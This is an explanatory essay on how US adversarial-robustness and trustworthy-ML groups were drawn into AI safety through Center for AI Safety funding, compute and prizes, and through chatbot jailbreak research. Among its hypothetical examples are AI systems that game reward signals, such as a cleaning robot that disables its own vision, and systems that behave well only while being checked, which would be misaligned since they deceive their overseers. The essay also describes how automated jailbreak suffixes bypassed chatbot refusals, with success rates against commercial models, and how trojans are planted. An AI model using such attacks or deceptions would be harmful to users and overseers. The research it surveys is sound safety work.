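# How US robustness and trustworthy machine learning groups came to frame their work as AI safety

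## What did these groups work on before 2022, and what did they call it?

AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Some people use the name for any harm, others only for misaligned systems, deliberate misuse and catastrophe, meaning mass death or a loss of human control. Until about 2022, most US university groups in machine learning did not use it for their own work. They studied how attackers fool a model, how a model leaks the data it learned from, how its errors fall on different groups of people, and how to explain its outputs. Each subject had its own name. After 2022, many of the same groups began to call their work AI safety or AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the limits its designers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how much the questions changed along with the name, and about what caused the change. The main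 proposed causes are research money, recruitment by a safety non-profit, scarce computing power, and the arrival of language models that every group could study.

### Attacks and defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. Its early practitioners worked on spam filters and malware detectors, which real attackers tried to evade. The subject changed in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny change to a photograph, often invisible to a person, could make an accurate image classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

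The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results and reads the label off the total. If an attacker may change each number by at most ε, the best attack moves each one up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the changes add together. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that the total then moves by εmn, where n is how many numbers the image contains and m is the average size of a weight. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 give a change of about 10.5, easily enough to flip a confident answer. Random noise of the same size would move the total by about 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, a simple classifier that told 3s from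 7s made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones. That attack used a much larger ε (0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), but people could still read the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks behave almost linearly and so fail for the same reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported evidence against this, finding that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is therefore reliable only for linear classifiers, although the attack also works on deep networks.

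At MIT, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem in the form that became standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets more wrong. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually those that move no pixel by more than ε. The attacker looks for the change δ in S that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average (the outer minimum). In practice, the trainer starts from a random change in S, repeatedly adjusts it in small steps that raise the loss, brings it back whenever it leaves S, and then trains the model on the altered input. Under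 the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, models trained this way kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Mądry's group concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and publicly challenged others to break theirs.

The weak point is the inner maximum, because an attack algorithm finds a bad change but nobody can be sure it has found the worst one. Certified defences instead compute an upper limit on the damage. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang did this at Stanford for networks with one hidden layer in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). They bounded how steeply the model's score can change anywhere inside the allowed set, replaced that bound with a slightly looser one that can be computed efficiently, and trained the network to keep it low. Their digit classifier had 4.2% error on clean images,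 and they proved that no attack with ε of 0.1 would push the error above 35%. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon reached a comparable guarantee at the same time in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017).

Proofs of this kind were hard to extend to large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) avoided this difficulty by adding heavy random noise to many copies of an image and taking the network's most common answer. This gave 49% provable accuracy on ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection. The guarantee covers only very small changes, because altering one colour value in one pixel by half its range would use up the whole permitted change.

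### Privacy, fairness and explanation

Differential privacy dates from 2006, when Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith gave a formal meaning to the idea that a published result should reveal almost nothing about any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a randomised procedure that publishes something computed from the data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

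$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in R].$$

Their founding result was a method of adding random noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the answer, divided by ε. Here ε measures privacy loss, not changes to pixels. One person changes a headcount by at most 1, so with an ε of 0.1 the noise is typically about 10, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but ruins a count of 20. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google applied the method to deep learning by limiting how much each training example could contribute to an update and adding noise to the sum of the contributions.

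Researchers in group fairness compare a model's errors across groups of people. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova, then at Carnegie Mellon, published one of the field's founding results, which showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 people, of whom 50 and 30 will reoffend. In each group, the tool catches 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 30 people, 12 of them wrongly, which is 17% of the 70 who would not have reoffended. Unless the tool makes no mistakes, those two error rates can be equal only if one of the 60% figures differs between the groups.

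Post-hoc explanation means explaining a trained model's output without examining the model's internals. The best-known early method is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published from the University of Washington in 2016. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of one input, then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. To test LIME, they purposely built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 students trusted that classifier before they saw explanations, and three did afterwards.

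Work on discrimination was usually called "fairness and accountability", and a dedicated academic conference used those words in its title in 2018. "Trustworthy machine learning" became an umbrella term for all of these subjects, which shared tools as well as related interests. For example, *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) replaced the correct label in the min-max formula above with the black-box model's own output, which yields explanations that hold up when the input shifts a little.

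### What "AI safety" meant at the time

Outside these groups, "AI safety" had a different meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, described it as a field concerned with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The people most associated with that concern worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and much of their work was closer to philosophy than to experiment.

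One paper tried to move the phrase into ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined their subject as accidents: a designer has a task in mind, and the system built for it does something harmful that nobody expected. They thought that arguing about superintelligence was unnecessary for this purpose and tended to produce speculation. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, and it illustrates their five problems:

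- The robot knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster (side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to learn from a person who can check its work only rarely (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It applies habits from one building in another where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

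Groups working on robustness would have recognised the fifth problem. Amodei and colleagues described a model trained on data from one distribution, p₀, and then used on data from another, p*. The model should often do well on p*, and it should know when it is doing badly. If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x) can correct for the shift. They warned that nobody can test from the available data whether the right answers have stayed the same, so a system that relies on this assumption may fail silently. An attack is also a shift, because the attacker's method defines a new distribution of inputs.

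So the two literatures were working on a common question well before they used the same name for it. They also shared an author, Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on *Concrete Problems* and, two years later, on the Stanford certified defence. The abstract of the Stanford paper presents the work as a way to end an arms race with attackers and does not mention safety. *Concrete Problems* ends by listing privacy, fairness, security and transparency as related topics that deserved support and might overlap with accidents.

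The overlap was limited. As *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out, safety researchers mostly studied how systems could fail without an attacker, while adversarial machine learning assumes there is one. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) criticizes earlier work for connecting distribution shift and AI safety only by informal analogy, without relating their formal definitions. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a broader list of safety problems that included monitoring and the systems around a model.

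Some outsiders had already applied the safety label to all these subjects. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers published worldwide up to 2019 and classed adversarial robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy as AI safety, along with value alignment and reward hacking. Interpretability contributed more growth than any other topic. But they searched databases by topic, so their counts show that three researchers in Zagreb thought the subjects belonged together, not what the writers of those papers, American or otherwise, called their own work. The journal with the most technical papers in the collection was *Expert Systems with Applications*, which suggests a good deal of applied work whose writers probably never thought about whether to call it AI safety.

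### Why defence research stalled

By then, researchers in adversarial machine learning were less optimistic than in 2017. A typical defence paper showed that known attacks failed against a new model, and within months somebody published an attack that succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explained a large share of these failures. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Some defences obscure the gradient, for instance by adding a step that has no usable gradient or by randomising the input. These attacks then fail, but the harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them by approximating the gradient. Of nine uncertified defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, seven relied on this effect.

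The remedy seemed to be adaptive evaluation, in which the inventors of a defence design attacks aimed at it. The practice spread from almost no papers in 2017 to nearly all of them by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they had picked from top conferences, although nearly all of these defences had gone through such an evaluation. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The inventors of all but one defence accepted the result, and the remaining team did not reply. The thirteen were not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, but they say they reported every defence they initially selected. Certified defences were attacked too. *Advances in adversarial attacks and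 defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" designed to get past them.

A second complaint was that even a perfect defence might not have mattered much. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google and Princeton argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most defence papers studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security problem. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to escape automatic detection. He can crop the picture, put a border round it or film a television screen, and his audience won't mind. He doesn't have to keep each pixel within ε of the original. Apruzzese and colleagues later worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection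 Systems* (2023).

The benchmark was still reasonable as a first step. A model that fails under tiny changes to its input will also fail under large ones, so resisting small perturbations is necessary for security, though far from sufficient. A fixed limit on perturbation size, ε, also lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. These are weaker reasons for a field to spend most of a decade on the benchmark, and by the early 2020s models still could not reliably resist small perturbations.

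Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues at IBM and Stony Brook University argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the publishing system made things worse. After seeing so many defences broken, reviewers came to suspect every new one, sometimes without evidence, and researchers lost the incentive to propose any. Attack papers got through review more easily. They criticise one from 2023, in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. Even when the attacker has only partial knowledge, the attack requires an accurate picture of about 24,700 record requests in a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140.

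How badly progress stalled depends on how it is measured. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits a decade of adversarial training and certified defences with steady progress on the standard benchmarks, but adds that many individual claims fail under stronger attacks. Adversarial training did survive the attacks that broke rival defences, and Eykholt and colleagues still call it the simplest method that measurably helps. Some of the researchers who broke those defences are more pessimistic. *Position* (2025), by Rando, Zhang and colleagues including Carlini and Tramèr, describes even the small-perturbation problem as largely unsolved. Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, gave a similar account to an AI safety audience in her December 2023 talk, *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*. She said that the field had made tremendous progress on attacks, but that progress on defences had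 been "extremely slow" and no effective general defence existed.

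## How did the Center for AI Safety recruit machine learning academics?

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Dan Hendrycks set out to group these scattered subjects under one name. He had published on robustness and on detecting unusual inputs since 2016 in standard machine learning terms, although he has written that he went into AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. He now directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that aims to reduce "societal-scale risks from AI". Its efforts to recruit academics followed a plan that he and his co-authors published in 2021 and 2022.

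The plan began with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote for machine learning researchers. Carlini had helped to break many published defences, and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the four authors, had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Unsolved Problems* defined ML safety as machine learning research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, very harmful events. It split the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring (noticing misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and "systemic safety" (using machine learning to protect a model's surroundings, such as by defending against cyberattacks).

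They argued for starting early with examples from ordinary engineering. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers did not plan for security, and decades of patches have not fixed the problem. Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. A reader could accept all of this without any opinion about superintelligence. In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author wrote a supplement for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It explained how each research area was supposed to lower the risk of extinction.

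### How old subjects became safety research

Adversarial robustness became relevant to alignment through a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming. Developers often train one network to score outputs as a human judge would, then train a second network to get high scores. The second network will favour outputs that the first overrates. Suppose that 1,000 possible answers all deserve a 5, and the scoring network gets 999 of them right but gives the last one a 9. Someone who picks answers at random will choose the overrated answer once in 1,000 tries on average, but a system that maximises the score will choose it every time. The system exploits the scoring network's errors as an attacker exploits an image classifier's, so a group that knew how to make classifiers resist attack had skills that alignment needed.

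Like Gilmer and colleagues three years earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues thought robustness research had concentrated too much on tiny changes to an image. They asked for work on attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender doesn't know about in advance. But they also welcomed better adversarial training and stronger certificates, so a group could continue its existing work and still be working on their list.

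The setting for anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those a model was trained on, changed more than its methods did. Hendrycks and colleagues compared future AI systems to nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, whose operators avoid disasters partly through early warnings. A detector for AI systems would give operators similar warnings and would also flag misuse, since malicious users have a reason to try new methods. It would need to raise few false alarms, or operators would start to ignore it. In 2021 this was a distant goal, because detectors for large images still could not reliably identify random noise as unusual.

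The third idea the agenda borrowed was the trojan, or backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, a face recognition system that guards a building might work properly except that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant the flaw by posting a few doctored images or snippets of code where developers will later scrape them for training data.

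Security researchers already studied trojans as a form of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues linked them to the worry that a capable system might learn to behave well only while somebody is checking, and mentioned Volkswagen, which built cars to get past emissions tests. A model with a trojan and a model that has learned to deceive both pass their tests and fail later, in circumstances that nobody examined. Trojans are easier to study, because a researcher can plant one and then see whether a detector finds it. But a planted trojan has a definite trigger and a known method of insertion, while a tendency to deceive that arose by itself during training might have neither, so a detector that finds trojans could miss it.

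The programme did not cover all of trustworthy machine learning. In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author gave privacy as an example of a problem outside it. The 2021 agenda included fairness as one of the values a system should learn, but not as a research area of its own.

### A plan for researchers who did not share the worry

The 2022 *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts explained the reasoning behind this approach. Hendrycks and his co-author argued that older safety research was too unsettled and mathematical to absorb many newcomers, while machine learning kept speeding up. They therefore wanted to use the habits of the machine learning community, which had solved many technical problems with benchmarks, conferences and citations, despite the flaws in those institutions. They thought that if someone could measure a safety problem with a number, researchers would compete to improve that number.

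They believed that most leading AI researchers had no sympathy for safety, and that anyone who opened with extinction was likely to lose credibility. They thought money alone would not win over these researchers, who had chosen their careers out of interest in the problems. Interesting, well-defined tasks might attract them, with funding, prizes and workshops as support. Hendrycks was already running a newsletter on this principle. He described it in *MLSN #3* as part of a larger community-building effort, and meant it to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community".

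If thousands of academics took up "safety" and most of them simply made models better at everything, the programme would hasten the dangers it was meant to reduce. Hendrycks and his co-author therefore asked researchers to show by measurement that a safety gain did not come with a gain in general ability. For example, a method that helps a classifier recognise unfamiliar images would pass if accuracy on familiar ones stayed at 76%, but not if that accuracy rose too.

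According to its *AI Safety Research* page, the Center for AI Safety follows this rule in its own work, excluding research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. Two papers listed there, from 2019 and 2020, are hard to reconcile with the rule. They are about how pre-training makes models more robust, and pre-training is also the standard way to make models more capable. Both papers predate the rule, and a robustness gain could in principle exceed what better general performance would explain. Still, the rule is hard to apply to robustness research, because larger and better-trained models are often more robust anyway.

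*Pragmatic AI Safety* also called for better incentives and a stronger safety culture, because Hendrycks and his co-author thought that technical work alone would not prevent a catastrophe. They saw it as a sign of a weak culture that many machine learning researchers dismissed AI safety. This may partly explain why the Center organised social events at conferences as well as doing research.

### The workshop, the contests and the prizes

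The most open attempt to bring discussion of extinction risk into machine learning was a workshop in December 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Outside groups can propose NeurIPS workshops, and that year the conference accepted 63 of 106 proposals (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). The workshop's organisers said in their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, that to their knowledge it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly.

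The Center for AI Safety offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. The explanation had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or how to reduce it. The call for papers covered the four areas of the 2021 agenda, so a researcher with a result on adversarial attacks or trojans could submit it, add the explanation and compete for both kinds of prize.

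A group at Oxford won one of the best-paper awards, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Its paper penalised a learning agent for affecting its surroundings, so that the agent would finish its task without causing side effects. *Concrete Problems* illustrates this problem with a knocked-over vase. The winners worked in control and verification, outside the United States, so this one award does not show that the prizes led American robustness groups to take up AI safety.

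The trojan contests followed the benchmark idea more closely, and contestants needed no view about the future of humanity to enter. At NeurIPS 2022, the Center asked competitors to detect hidden behaviour in networks, to find out how hard this is when the behaviour "is trying to stay hidden", in the words of its *Field Building* page. The Center helped to host a second contest in 2023 and added a track on red-teaming language models, which means trying to make them misbehave. More than 125 teams sent in over 3,400 entries, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #28* (2023).

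Other prizes rewarded specific changes in research direction. At ECCV 2022, a computer vision conference, the Center gave three best-paper awards for work on robustness to attacks that people can see or that the defender did not foresee, as the 2021 agenda had proposed. A later competition, SafeBench, offered $250,000 for new ways to measure safety, split into five prizes of $20,000 and three of $50,000. By the end of 2024, 120 researchers had registered, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024).

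The Center also ran a free online course on ML safety. People accepted into a guided version got discussion groups, mentors and a small stipend, and students who found a research mentor could get $2,000 scholarships. Two guided rounds in 2023 took in about 100 students, researchers and engineers. A different course, based on a textbook written for people outside machine learning, had 240 participants in 2024. The Center also held social events at conferences. Roughly 300 researchers came to each of two in 2023, at ICML and NeurIPS, and an estimated 200 or more came to those at ICML and ICLR in 2024. These are the Center's own counts, and it does not say how many of the people were American, how many were new to the subject or how many went on to do safety research.

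### Free computing

In February 2023 the Center gave outside researchers free access to a computing cluster with 256 A100s, Nvidia chips made for training and running large models. Few professors had anything like that for their own use. Because capacity was limited, the offer was "primarily for professors", according to the Center's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form.

The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* lists the conditions for using its cluster. The lead researcher on a project could initially add four collaborators, and users had no fixed limit on chips or hours. But staff had to approve each project in advance, and anyone who used the cluster for something else could lose access. Applicants could choose a topic from the 2021 agenda or the course, or justify another one by its effect on ML safety. Work on general capabilities was not allowed, including work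 that made models safer by making them more capable. Users reported on their progress three times a year, just after the deadlines for the big conferences.

By November 2023 the Center reported that its cluster had around 200 users and had supported 63 projects and 32 papers. Of the labs that answered its survey, 70% said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had sped up their research significantly. A year later the Center reported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from 2024, with more than 4,000 citations between them.

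The Center collected all these figures itself. The 2023 newsletter names three papers and refers to 24 more, which makes 27, not 32. It does not give the number of labs that answered the survey, and those that did were replying to the organisation that decided whether they kept their access. The question was also narrower than it sounds. A lab that says its project was impossible "in its current scope" may mean that it would have run the same study on smaller models. In that case, the answer shows that the cluster made the work bigger, but not that it changed what the lab worked on.

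The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page, in a copy from September 2025, gives the posts of sixteen professors the center supported, twelve of them at US universities, including two at Berkeley and two at Stanford. Some of the papers listed there are on subjects that early safety researchers would have recognised, such as whether language models lie. Others come from computer security, including two studies by David Wagner and colleagues that used machine learning to detect Android malware and to find vulnerabilities in source code. Another supported project, DecodingTrust, kept the word "trust" in its title and examined GPT models for toxicity, bias, robustness, privacy and fairness, which are nearly all the main concerns of trustworthy machine learning.

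By the time of that copy, the Center had restricted new outside applications for the cluster to researchers who already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a private research funder.

### Who paid, and what the Center asked people to sign

Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of AI safety research. In February 2023 it recommended a grant of $1,433,000, recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). Most of the description concerns a fellowship for philosophers, but the grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes at NeurIPS 2022. Open Philanthropy, whose stated concern was the potential risks of advanced AI, therefore helped pay for a workshop on a subject that American groups had studied for years without calling it AI safety.

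Schmidt Sciences made Hendrycks a fellow in 2023 and later paid for SafeBench. He advises the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. The Center says it also helped to start a $20 million safety fund at the National Science Foundation.

In May 2023 the Center asked people to sign its Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed it, including academics who worked on security and robustness, such as Dawn Song of Berkeley. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and the president of the European Commission quoted the sentence in full in her annual address. The Center claims that the statement put extinction firmly within the range of acceptable public discussion. If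 so, the change would have mattered to academics, because a year earlier Hendrycks had expected that raising the subject would harm a researcher's reputation.

Signatures are the clearest available evidence that some of these academics shared the Center's concern, but that evidence is limited. The sentence they signed did not specify how AI might cause extinction or how likely this was, so someone who put the chance at 1% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 50%. Signing also did not commit anyone to a line of research.

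### Did participants adopt the Center's views or only its resources?

The Center did not require the researchers it helped to share its views. It asked cluster users to print an acknowledgement saying that their conclusions "do not necessarily reflect the views of the sponsors", and it promised to make clear on its website that it had only supported their work. It controlled the topics, and it had chosen ones that many groups already liked. The workshop's organisers set aside half of the prize money for explaining the link to existential risk, which suggests they did not expect most robustness researchers to do so without being paid.

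Published research does not suggest a mass conversion to worrying about extinction either. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* summarises a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023, only a very small fraction of which dealt explicitly with extinction. The review covers AI safety research worldwide, so it is weak evidence about the few hundred people who used the Center's cluster or entered its contests. Researchers may also leave their motives out of their papers. The titles of Hendrycks's own 2019 robustness papers rarely suggest a concern about extinction, though he has said he was worried about it at the time.

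Some academics did more than accept the computing time. In October 2025 Hendrycks published *A Definition of AGI*, which proposes a way to measure how far AI is from the abilities of a well-educated adult. His co-authors include Song; Bo Li, who led DecodingTrust; Matthias Hein, a robustness researcher at Tübingen in Germany; and Christian Szegedy, whose group discovered adversarial examples in 2013. None of them needed the paper for their work on attacks and defences, so they probably took the prospect of human-level AI seriously, though they may not have agreed with Hendrycks about what would follow from it.

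Hendrycks foresaw that many recruits would not share his motives. In 2022, he and his co-author warned that research only indirectly connected to extinction could drift from its purpose if the people doing it cared about something else. They wanted researchers and grant-makers who cared about that purpose to keep watch over the field. The Center could do this through its cluster's approval process by refusing projects that had drifted, but only while the researchers needed its machines.

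The difference in motives may also matter less than it seems. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hendrycks said he focuses on AI's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and that models must resist attempts to bypass their safeguards so that people cannot turn them into weapons. A security researcher can work on that problem simply because attackers exist, and could go on thinking of it as computer security even though the Center would count the result as progress against catastrophe.

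## Why did chatbots bring adversarial and alignment research together?

A chatbot's main safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the model learns many things the company would not want it to repeat. The company then trains it on examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and on people's ratings of its answers. The industry calls this second stage alignment. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began using social media to share jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a chatbot produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

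Whether a chatbot keeps to its developer's limits is an alignment question. Researchers can't answer it just by sending typical requests and counting the refusals, because anyone can type anything into a public chatbot and keep trying until something works. The limits have to hold even for inputs designed to get past them. Researchers in adversarial machine learning had studied that kind of problem in image classifiers for a decade. Chatbots also had real attackers with an obvious motive, which Gilmer and colleagues had found missing from that research in 2018.

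### What changed when the target was a chatbot

Someone who attacks an image classifier solves the inner half of Mądry's min-max formula. Someone who attacks a chatbot solves a problem that looks much the same:

$$\text{Image classifier:}\quad \max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\qquad\qquad \text{Chatbot:}\quad \max_{p\in P}\ J\big(f_\theta(p)\big)$$

The left side is the familiar search for a small change δ to one image x. On the right, p is a prompt, P is the set of all prompts the chat window accepts, and f_θ(p) is the chatbot's response. The judge J outputs 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

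Researchers who attacked image classifiers allowed only changes too small to alter what the picture shows, typically up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value. They needed this limit because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has made no mistake. Attacks on text classifiers had a similar difficulty, since changing a few words in a film review can change whether it is favourable. Refusal is simpler because no wording of a request should get a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, so the attacker can use any wording. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) called this threat model (what an attacker can do and wants to do) "substantially more clear-cut" than those for other attacks.

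Attacks on chatbots also have a different goal from attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial image makes a classifier get something wrong, whereas a jailbreak gets a chatbot to do something it can do but should not. Improving an image classifier reduces its mistakes, but making a chatbot more capable gives attackers more abilities to misuse.

The judge J is harder to evaluate than L. A computer can calculate L exactly, along with which small change to each pixel would raise it. Harm has no formula, so somebody has to read the response or write a program to judge it. Text is also harder to search than images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly to see whether that helps but can't change a word by a similarly small amount.

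The two fields came together on only part of alignment. Zou and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word in the narrow sense common among people who work on language models, to mean making sure a model does not generate harmful content. A system that quietly pursued the wrong goal would also be misaligned, even with no attacker involved, and jailbreak research does not test for this.

### The papers of summer 2023

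In their June 2023 paper *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues set out to "unify" adversarial and alignment research. They worked at Google DeepMind, Stanford, the University of Washington and ETH Zurich, and several had long records in adversarial machine learning. They called their subject adversarial alignment, meaning how well an aligned model behaves when an attacker gives it the worst input they can construct.

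Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons for studying adversarial inputs: real attackers exist, and engineers can learn about a system from its worst case even if nobody is attacking it. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, might want to know how a car handles the worst possible road without expecting anyone to set a trap. The paper took the second approach, which also suits people worried about extinction. It noted that some alignment researchers think advanced models must be aligned to avoid an existential catastrophe, and that if this is true, a single successful attack could be devastating. Readers who doubted this could still care about the security risks of existing products, and the experiments were the same for both groups.

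At first the results looked good for alignment. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing automatic attacks on text models. In the easier of two set-ups, the stronger attack made GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, produce toxic text 84% of the time. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot whose training discouraged such text.

Researchers who had seen the defences of 2018 and 2020 broken had reason to distrust a low number like that, because a weak attack would also produce one. So Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks themselves. They tried huge numbers of inputs to GPT-2 to build puzzles that definitely had a solution, then checked whether each attack could find one. The stronger attack solved 11% of the puzzles, and only 31% when allowed ten times as much text to work with, so its failure on Vicuna was little evidence that Vicuna was robust.

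Carlini and colleagues then attacked chatbots that accept images, where the old methods work directly because pixels can change by small amounts. These attacks succeeded every time on every model they tried. The models were small and open, and the test for toxicity was crude, because it counted any response containing a listed word as toxic, even if the chatbot went on to call that word inappropriate. But the image attacks showed that a chatbot's safety training could fail completely, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also make it fail.

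A month later, Zou and colleagues published such an attack. The group, from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind, included Carlini and Nasr. They replaced the judge with a quantity a computer could calculate, roughly how likely the model was to comply, and ran an automatic search for added text that raised it across many requests and several open models at once. They mostly used existing techniques. They thought earlier work had missed the result partly because it focused on fooling text classifiers, where adding gibberish proves little.

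On Vicuna, the attack obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. More surprisingly, text that the team had developed entirely on open models also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. They sent 388 harmful requests to each:

| Model | Complied with the plain request | Complied with at least one attacked version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
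| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column counts an attack as successful if any of several attack texts worked on a request. This favors the attacker, though a real attacker could also try several. GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 hardly ever complied, but Zou and colleagues were cautious about concluding that newer models were becoming safer. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and attacks on images were already known to carry over best between related models, so Claude 2 may have been protected partly by being unlike Vicuna. The researchers also got Claude 2 to comply in some cases by adjusting the conversation by hand.

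Researchers drew a gloomy lesson from computer vision, where after ten years developers almost never used the best defences against adversarial images, because these were slow, made models perform worse and stopped only a narrow class of attacks. If defences for language models had the same problems, adding safety training to a model that could already produce harmful text might be the wrong approach altogether.

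### Why refusal training fails

Also in July 2023, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered an explanation by proposing two ways in which safety training can fail. All three researchers worked at Berkeley, and Steinhardt had already published in both fields.

One reason attacks on chatbots can succeed is competing objectives. A developer trains one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing would conflict strongly with the first two objectives. Another reason is mismatched generalization. The first stage of training covers a much wider variety of text than the safety stage, so the model can understand some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse.

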